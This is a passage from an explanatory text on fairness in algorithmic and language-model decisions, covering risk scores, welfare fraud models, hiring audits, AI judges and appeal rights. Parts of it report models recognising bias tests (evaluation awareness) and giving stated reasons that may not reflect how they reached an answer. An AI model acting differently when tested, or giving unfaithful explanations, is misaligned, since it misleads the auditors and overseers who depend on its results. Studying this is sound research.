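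How much the gap matters depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence than low-risk ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences would differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With six extra months and COMPAS's gap of about 21 percentage points, the Black defendants among them would serve about 1.3 months more on average than the white defendants. If a high score instead led to an offer of housing or drug treatment, a false positive could leave someone better off. A court that jails people based on a score has more reason to worry about unequal error rates than a probation office that uses it to offer help.

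### Fairer than whom?

Without the tool, a person would make the decision, and people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. They describe an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. In sentencing or benefits decisions, noise makes the outcome depend partly on who handles the case, whereas a formula always gives the same result for the same inputs.

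Removing noise does not remove bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The average squared error of a set of judgements is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose judges set sentences that are one month too long on average, with a spread of four months. Their average squared error is 1 + 16 = 17. A formula that always adds three months too many has a squared error of only 9, so it is more accurate by this standard, but every defendant serves too long. The argument for using a formula to reduce noise is strongest where someone has also checked the formula for bias.

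Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known case for algorithms over judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used more than 750,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear from the current charge, criminal record and age, leaving out race. They simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

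Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. If judges jail people for good reasons that the record does not show, such as visible agitation in the courtroom, then released defendants with the same record are a poor guide to how the jailed ones would have behaved. The researchers therefore relied on differences between judges, since some were more lenient than others and chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, treat the 10 that the model rates riskiest as jailed, and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear. They know the outcome for all 80, so they can compare the model's choices with the strict judge's without guessing what any jailed person would have done.

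The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports that, with the same number of people in jail, the model could have cut failures to appear by 24.7 percent and other crime by 11.1 percent. Or it could have cut the number of people jailed by about 42 percent with no increase in failures to appear. Such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. But these results come from simulations, and no court used the model. The larger claims about releasing jailed defendants also depend on assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved. Judges may also care about things other than the predicted outcome, such as the harm done by violent crime.

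More recent work corrects the prediction itself. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace algorithmic discrimination to inputs that differ systematically between people who would behave the same way if released. For example, a heavily policed group might have longer records for the same conduct. They measured these differences using the near-random assignment of New York bail judges, then removed them. The new algorithms were also more accurate, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes. Removing this kind of bias therefore need not reduce accuracy, but the four measures still conflict.

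*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection covering 4,681 children. Teams of social workers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and for some families they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's removal into foster care. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available, and they were free to ignore it.

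Hospital visits for injuries fell by 29 percent among the children whose teams had the score, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income halved. The teams also investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no measurable increase in harm. Grimon and Mills favour the explanation that the score summarised the family's history, which freed the teams to concentrate on the new allegation. They also estimated that an algorithm deciding alone would have produced larger disparities than the teams with the score did. Their comparison of harm was too imprecise to show which arrangement protects children better.

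Black children made up about 4 percent of the children in contact with that agency, but they appear in more than half of referrals in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions there before and after the county introduced a similar tool in 2016. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from the home by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. Because the study had no random assignment, these results depend on the assumption that both groups would have followed similar trends without the tool. Two of the three researchers had also done contract work for the county.

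The county's workers also narrowed the gap in investigations to 9 percent, when the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent, according to a study cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). In Allegheny, then, the gap was smaller when workers used the tool than when they worked without it, and smaller than the tool would have produced alone. Combining the two does not always help. The same paper cites work in which judges' discretion widened racial gaps in pretrial detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which algorithmic advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants but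 still had a disparate racial impact among high-risk defendants.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

All the group measures except equal selection rates compare a system's output with a recorded outcome. If the record is biased, a system can pass every test and still be unfair.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a clear example in software that American health systems were using to select patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the sickest patients, but its developers had trained it to predict health costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score had equal predictive value for cost in both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the same score, Black patients therefore had about 26 percent more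 chronic conditions. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A more capable model would not have solved this problem, because it would have predicted costs more precisely and so reproduced the difference in spending more faithfully. The developers had to change what the model predicted, for example by including illness as well as cost. They could find out that this change was needed only by comparing the scores with information outside the training data.

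The child protection tools have a similar weakness. They predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, which is only a stand-in for whether the child is in danger. If investigators remove Black children more readily, an accurate tool will give Black children higher scores. Grimon and Mills used hospital records in their evaluation instead of relying on removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that both kinds of error fell for Black and white children in Allegheny, but they defined those errors using later removals. The fall in injuries in the hospital records is therefore stronger evidence that a tool helped children.

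### Amsterdam's live test

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The city tried to design the model to be free of bias, then tested it on real applicants. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a false positive is a serious intrusion. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

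Journalists at Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* designed their own tests, which the city ran on its confidential data. The original model looked very different depending on the measure:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
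| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The last row shows that flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

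To do this, it reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. However, the two groups differed more than before in the share of their flags that were wrong. The disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city had not tried to protect, also grew.

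The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model in mid-2023. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model flagged more applications than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved scrutiny. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

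The training data explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, so a cut-off that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix but finds the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 80 people from equal numbers of women and men, a split of 44 women and 36 men would produce a gap of 22 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The evidence is also limited because the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

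The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated 500,000 euros on development and 35,000 on a consultancy. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim is based on the tests done before the pilot.

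Caseworkers went back to screening applications by hand, although the city's analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model disadvantaged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to this process was also a decision. His point is fair, because the city held the model to a standard that its existing process had already failed. But the model was no better at finding problem applications, so it offered little benefit to justify the risk of new errors. A council representing benefit recipients had opposed the project from early on, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

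### What a claim of fairness has to specify

The claim "this system is fair" is too vague to test. The person making it has to name the decision, the groups and the measure, and explain why they chose that measure, since another may give the opposite answer. They also have to say which outcome they used, who recorded it and whether the recorders might have been biased. They need to compare the system with an alternative, such as the officials who made the decision before, and provide results from live use with enough cases to rule out chance.

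An adequate claim about the hardship payments discussed earlier might read: "Over six months, the system wrongly refused 4 percent of eligible disabled applicants and 4 percent of other eligible applicants. Independent reviewers judged eligibility in a random sample of 5,000 files. In the previous year, officials working alone wrongly refused 9 percent of the first group and 6 percent of the second." An applicant could dispute any part of this, including the choice to measure wrongful refusals rather than delays.

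A system can be fair to each group separately but unfair to people who belong to two of them. Suppose there are 200 honest applicants, 50 each of migrant women, migrant men, other women and other men. If a system wrongly flags 10 migrant women and 10 other men, it has flagged 10 percent of women, men, migrants and non-migrants, but 20 percent of migrant women and no migrant men. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned Amsterdam of this problem before its pilot. Testing every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few people in each to measure reliably, so an agency has to decide which combinations matter most.

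Results from one organisation can also hide a pattern across many. If ten employers each reject half their applicants independently, about one in a thousand people who apply to all ten will get ten rejections. If all ten use the same score and cut-off, half of them will. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms, and found clear racial disparities. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Each employer could report its own figures honestly without seeing these repeated rejections, because only the vendor, or a regulator with access to its records, could count them.

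## How language models decide hiring and legal cases

An employer can give a general-purpose language model a job advertisement and a CV and ask whether to call the applicant, without first building a scoring formula. A court or agency could do the same with a case file. Researchers have tested models in both roles, mostly with invented applicants and cases so they could change one detail and see whether the decision changed.

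### Changing only the name

Hiring tests of language models copy field experiments on employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and found that those with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. This gap is the human baseline for the tests of language models.

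In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on fourteen language models. They built four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers showed the model one applicant at a time, along with the advertisement's employer, job title, location and date, and required it to answer "yes" or "no" to a callback.

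Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named applicant got a callback in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024 pairs, gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for testing so many models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

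Gao and colleagues suggest that the oldest model reproduced a bias in the text it learned from. They propose that the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour then overcorrected for this bias in later models, and that better methods have since reduced the overcorrection. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024 and no clear gap in 2026. But the study did not compare the same model before and after this training, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. The contrast between generations also depends on a single early model. Size may matter as well as age, because a small Llama model from Meta had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while a larger one released four months later had no clear racial gap.

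Comparing these models with employers in percentage points can mislead. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a callback gap of about 3.2 percentage points, which meant 50 percent more callbacks for White names because employers called back so few applicants. If a model called back half of all applicants with Black names, the same gap would mean only about 6 percent more.

A model can also treat individuals unequally when the gap between groups is zero, because differences that favour each group equally often cancel out. Among the later models, the share of pairs with different answers ranged from 2.3 to 15 percent. Each of those pairs fails the twin test described earlier, whether prejudice or chance caused the difference.

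### What an audit can establish

Other audits of language models have found bias in both directions, but the audits differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why. One possible reason is the form of the question. In a study of charitable aid by Lukk (2026), the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this happens generally, an auditor could find bias in either direction by choosing whether the models rate or rank applicants.

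In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested this in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. The form of the question made no detectable difference. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant gap after correction. The gap in callbacks was 0.2 percentage points, and its margin of error excluded the 1.6-point gap found among employers. However, that figure pools all five models, so a 1-point gap in one model and no gap in the others would also average out to 0.2.

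The order of the candidates did affect the rankings. Those listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so order may not matter more than demographics. An employer can easily deal with the order effect by shuffling the candidates and asking the model again.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether models could tell that they were being tested. When four candidates had identical records and names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of free-form answers and every time they chose from a list. They also ranked candidates equal every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, and called those requests bias tests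 just as often. This weakens the case that the models hid a racial preference because they recognised the test. Identical records justify a tie, so the ties are not evidence of bias or of its absence.

Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test to get informative rankings. They gave the four candidates records of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. The models' responses then identified the request as a bias test, unprompted, only 2 percent of the time. Recognition of a test, which safety researchers call evaluation awareness, is less of a worry for Gao and colleagues' design because it never presented the two matching applicants together.

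A finding of "biased" or "unbiased" therefore applies only to a particular version of a model doing a particular task. The gap in GPT-3.5-turbo is not evidence about GPT-5.4-mini, which showed none. "Unbiased" can only mean that any bias was too small for the test to find. Vohra and Ravikiran measured this limit by planting disparities in some of the data. Their method recovered a planted disparity of 0.5 almost exactly but could not reliably detect one of 0.1. In hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or medicine.

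Auditors can also create an apparent bias by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran first found that rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the result, shifting it by 0.32. They then noticed that the Black and White names had appeared on different applications in that part of the study. Among applications that appeared with both Black and White names, the shift was 0.01.

### Bias without names

Swapping names detects only the bias that names trigger. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names and contact details removed. It counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median, then compared selection rates between groups. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate as a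 sign of possible discrimination. In nine language models, the ratio for the least-selected racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o, for example, selected 77 percent of Asian candidates, 69 percent of White candidates, 66 percent of Black candidates and 59 percent of Native American candidates.

These gaps must come from something in the CVs other than names, so an audit that swaps names would have missed them. The groups may have differed in how well they suited the jobs, or the models may have marked people down for features that correlate with race but are irrelevant to the work. Selection rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

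Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells its own hiring model. They report that the model's lowest racial ratio was 0.957 and that it was more accurate than the language models. They counted a prediction as accurate if it matched whether the candidate had got an interview, an offer or the job. If any of the employers had used Eightfold's score to choose whom to interview, the score would have influenced some of the outcomes used to test it. The result needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that employers should measure selection rates among real applicants as well as running name-swapping tests.

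Agents acting on a person's behalf may also make many small choices based on assumptions about that person's group. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 invented identities that differed in race, gender or politics, then had it choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They found 506 situations in which the model's choices differed by group. Across 20 choices between formal and informal channels, the model chose the formal one 40 percent of the time when given Native American and Pacific Islander identities, compared with 57 percent for White, Black and Asian identities. An agent that behaved this way for a real user might text a childcare provider instead of booking through the provider's website, which would have left a record.

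The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because Alexander and colleagues searched for it. They tried 804 combinations of activity and characteristic, rewrote a failed scenario up to three times, and kept those that passed a 5 percent significance test. With up to four attempts per combination, chance alone would produce at most about 150 cases, so most of the 506 are probably real, but some are not.

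In a later part of the study, 500 people made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, picking the one that more urgently needed review. Participants prioritized cases with high stakes and those in which every agent in a group chose the same way, and paid less attention to the size of the gap. Some accepted stereotypes they already believed. When agents with female identities were more likely than those with male identities to sound an alarm at a stranger, one participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another found it realistic. Public reviewers can therefore notice harms that a statistical threshold would miss, but they cannot replace statistical measurement.

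### Two experiments with judges

A judge may have to choose between applying a rule and doing what seems fair. Lawyers call a judge who sticks to the rule a formalist, and one whose decisions also respond to fairness or sympathy a realist.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and the same was true of law students in the earlier experiment. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

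Each of the four versions had only about eight of the 31 judges, so a single judge could change a result by more than 12 percentage points. The experiment is better evidence about GPT-4o than about judges in general.

*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's follow-up, tested GPT-5 on an ordinary legal problem that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, describes the design. Some judges sat in an imagined court in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, where, under a flexible standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case applies. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state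 where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

The Czech magazine Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
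| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Not all language models follow the law every time, since two of the seven tested did no better than chance. The experiments also do not establish that judges decide by sympathy. In the accident case, neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

Posner and Saran counted any departure from the doctrine as an error, so the figure of 52 percent does not mean that judges get nearly half of their cases wrong. They acknowledge that a flexible standard gives judges discretion, which some may have used to avoid a result they thought unjust. Discretion better explains departures from South Dakota's standard than from Wyoming's rule, which leaves little room for it. The judges followed the Wyoming rule somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, so discretion probably does not explain all the departures. In a lecture reported in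 the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the judges had occasionally made factual or legal errors.

Posner is nevertheless sceptical about replacing judges. Models learn law from published opinions, which give what he calls the "official story" of how judges decide, and this may differ from judges' actual motives. He also pointed out that law students apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. People probably wouldn't want a student to decide a murder sentence, but a driver who wants to know which state's law covers her accident may well prefer a careful student to an experienced judge who is right half the time. The experiment is good evidence in favour of the best models for technical questions with a settled answer.

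### When the rule gives a harsh result

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice. The study covered six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties, or when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained much more rigid than people.

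The models also varied far less than people did, which is one of the main arguments for letting a model decide.

Contract disputes test that argument. Ori Katz's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which one party to a contract suffered serious hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or agreed to share the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. A supplier whose warehouse had burned down could expect consistent answers from the model, but they would almost always be the harshest available.

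Consistency can hide unjust decisions. A hypothetical benefits agency refuses appeals filed more than 28 days after a decision, but the law allows an exception where refusal would be unjust. Of 100 late appeals, five come from people who were in hospital and deserve the exception. A formalist model refuses all 100. Human officers accept three of the five, plus ten of the other 95 out of sympathy.

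The model makes five mistakes and the officers make twelve, so the model is more consistent and more accurate. But the exception was meant to protect five people, and the model gets all five of their cases wrong. An agency that measured only accuracy and consistency would choose the model, which would in effect repeal the exception.

The officers' record is not fair either. They may have felt sorrier for people who wrote well or reminded them of themselves, and the other late claimants got nothing. This is the best argument for formalism. If legislators want an exception for people in hospital, they can write it into the rule, and everyone in hospital gets it. But nobody can list every good excuse in advance, which is why laws so often use words like "reasonable" and "unjust". An agency could have a model apply the deadline and pass a claim to an officer whenever the claimant gives an excuse.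 That would keep most of the consistency, if the model reliably recognised excuses.

Katz and Zamir tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may balance law and justice better. The accident experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the doctrine every time, even in South Dakota. But that case did not involve a rule that led to a plainly unjust result, so it is only indirect evidence.

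Language models can decide cases consistently and still share human prejudices. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that language models were more consistent than human jurors and convicted less often, in 21 percent of cases compared with 49 percent. But both the models and the people were biased against White defendants, partly because of stereotypes that link race with particular crimes.

Studies of sentencing run into a related problem, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark and found that every model came closer to it than the judges did. The paper suggests that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately than judges. The result is good evidence that models reduce inconsistency, but weak evidence that their sentences are just, because an average evens out the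 differences between judges and not the errors they share. If most judges sentence a certain offence too harshly, a model that matches their average will score better than a judge who gives the right sentence.

### Asking a model what words mean

A judge can also ask a model a narrower question, such as what a word ordinarily means. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not determine the outcome. Kieffaber (2026) compares Newsom's 2024 opinion with the moment the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Supporters argue that a model has learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing, so its answer reflects how people use a word and leaves less room for the judge's own preferences.

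Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject this argument. They object that a judge still has to make discretionary choices to infer a word's ordinary meaning, such as which model to use and how to phrase the question. They also argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement, and that taking the meaning of the law from a crowd of writers has no democratic legitimacy.

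Courts could partly answer the objection about discretion by fixing the model and the wording of the question in advance and publishing every answer. The objection about value judgements is harder to answer, because deciding whether a trampoline is landscaping also decides whether an insurer has to pay, and common usage may not settle which of two reasonable readings a court should choose.

The same difficulty applies to the legal standard of what a "reasonable person" would do. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), Duke researchers compared chatbots' judgements of reasonableness with people's and found that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others. Even a perfect match would only establish what people think is reasonable. If most landlords in a city ignore faulty wiring, a court may still have to call the practice unreasonable.

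### One model in many institutions

Monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same model, or on models with the same faults. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety. In hiring, monoculture can lead to the repeated rejections described earlier, because one error can cause every employer using these models to reject the same person.

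This harm does not require any extra mistakes. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, for a total of 1,000 wrongful rejections. If the mistakes are independent, about 650 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten employers. If the employers share a model, all ten wrongly reject the same 100 people and accept the other 900. Most applicants do slightly better under the shared model, but it does more harm because someone who needs one job loses little from one rejection and a great deal from ten.

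Human employers also make correlated mistakes. The field experiments found that names affected callbacks across many companies, so some applicants already faced the same prejudice repeatedly. But recruiters vary, and an applicant whom one misjudges may impress the next. A shared model that gives the same answer to the same file removes that second chance along with the inconsistency. In the late-appeals example, if every agency used the same formalist model, the five people who had been in hospital would lose everywhere they applied.

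A shared model has the advantage that its supplier can correct an error for every user at once, but the supplier can also introduce errors that way. An employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have switched from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, perhaps without noticing, and so would every other employer that made the same move.

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use the software, so a fault in it could affect applicants across much of the economy.

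Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. The later models that Gao and colleagues tested came from eight companies, and all of them either leaned the same way on race or showed no clear lean. A shared average lean does not prove that the models reject the same individuals, but a regulator could check by sending the same 1,000 files to three models and counting the people all three reject. If each model rejects 20 percent and their decisions are unrelated, all three should reject about eight people. Weak applicants deserve rejection from every model, so the regulator should count only people whom independent reviewers consider qualified. If all three models rejected 100 of these qualified people, using several suppliers would have done little to protect them.

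## Fair procedure, reasons and appeal

An audit may reveal that several suppliers' models reject the same qualified people, but it won't get any of them a job. A rejected applicant also needs to find out what happened and have some way to challenge it. Procedural fairness concerns how an institution treats the person affected while it reaches a decision, whatever the decision turns out to be. Its main parts are:

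- Notice: the person learns what the institution is considering, and on what evidence, in time to respond.
- A hearing: she can put her own facts and arguments to the decider, in writing or in person.
- An impartial decider: whoever decides has no stake in the result and has not already settled it.
- Reasons: the institution explains why it decided as it did.
- Appeal: someone else with the power to change the decision looks at it again.

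The more a person could lose from a decision, the more procedure, explanation and opportunity to appeal she should get. A parking fine may need only a letter and a form for objections, but a parent who could lose custody of a child needs a full hearing.

An institution can wrong someone even if its decision is correct. Suppose an agency stops a man's housing benefit because its records show that he has left the district. The records are right, and he no longer qualifies. But the agency sends no letter, so he finds out when his rent payment fails. Staff cannot tell him why the money stopped, and he has nobody to appeal to. The agency owed him a warning and an explanation even though it no longer owed him the benefit. It would have treated him the same way if it had confused him with another man of the same name, and he cannot tell whether it did.

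*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only because one person made the effort to check the result. More accurate systems make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to correct. An agency that cuts its error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent still gets 1,000 of every 100,000 decisions wrong, and its staff may be less inclined to believe the people who complain.

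### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Robodebt, which raised debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, gave recipients poor notice and almost no hearing. Early letters asked them to confirm their income but did not make clear that the agency would average it if they didn't. Some letters went to old addresses. The agency then treated the averaged figure as a debt unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes with payslips from years before. This reversed the usual burden of proof, which requires a government to show that somebody owes it money.

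Appeals helped some individuals but did not stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal such rulings or change its practice, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

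In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded ruinous repayments from many more. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The clearest failures were of impartiality and appeal. In one investigation, the authority stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used the same childminding agency before examining their individual cases. It also chose applications to check using a risk model in which one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials checking an application received no information about why the model had picked it, so they could not have told the parents.

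Parents could go to court, but the courts applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority. A parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

Advanced AI caused neither affair. Robodebt's calculation was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The Dutch risk model did direct suspicion at foreigners, but people stopped the payments, and officials and judges insisted on full repayment. A language model that applied the same rules perfectly would have produced the same debts. Better technology would have helped only if someone had used it to question the rules, and in Australia the lawyers had already questioned them.

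### Three kinds of explanation

Someone who asks why a system refused her may want to know which factors influenced the output, what justifies the refusal, or what she could change to get another result. These questions can have quite different answers.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores more than 50 points. It gives 10 points for each missed payment, 25 for living at the current address for less than a year, and 1 for every 100 dollars of card debt. An applicant with two missed payments, a recent move and 1,500 dollars of debt scores 20 + 25 + 15 = 60. The move contributed most to her refusal. She could reverse the refusal by paying off 1,000 dollars of debt, although the debt contributed least. Neither fact justifies the refusal. To justify it, the lender would need evidence that recent movers default more often, and an argument that it is fair to penalize someone who may have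 moved to escape a violent partner.

A lender explaining what an applicant could change can also choose which change to mention. The applicant could instead wait until she has lived at her address for a year, which would take her score to 35. If the lender mentions only the debt, its explanation is true, but it may have chosen the one that suits it best.

The most useful explanation depends on what the person wants to do next. A Robodebt recipient needed to know which factors produced her debt. If the agency had told her it assumed she earned the same amount every fortnight, she would have known which payslips to send. A Dutch parent who knew which receipt was missing needed a justification for having to repay a whole year's benefit, and the authority had no good one.

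### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model can write any of these explanations fluently, but the explanation is more text from the same model. Training rewards answers that people or automated graders rate highly, and they may rate a plausible account of a decision highly even if it is false. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

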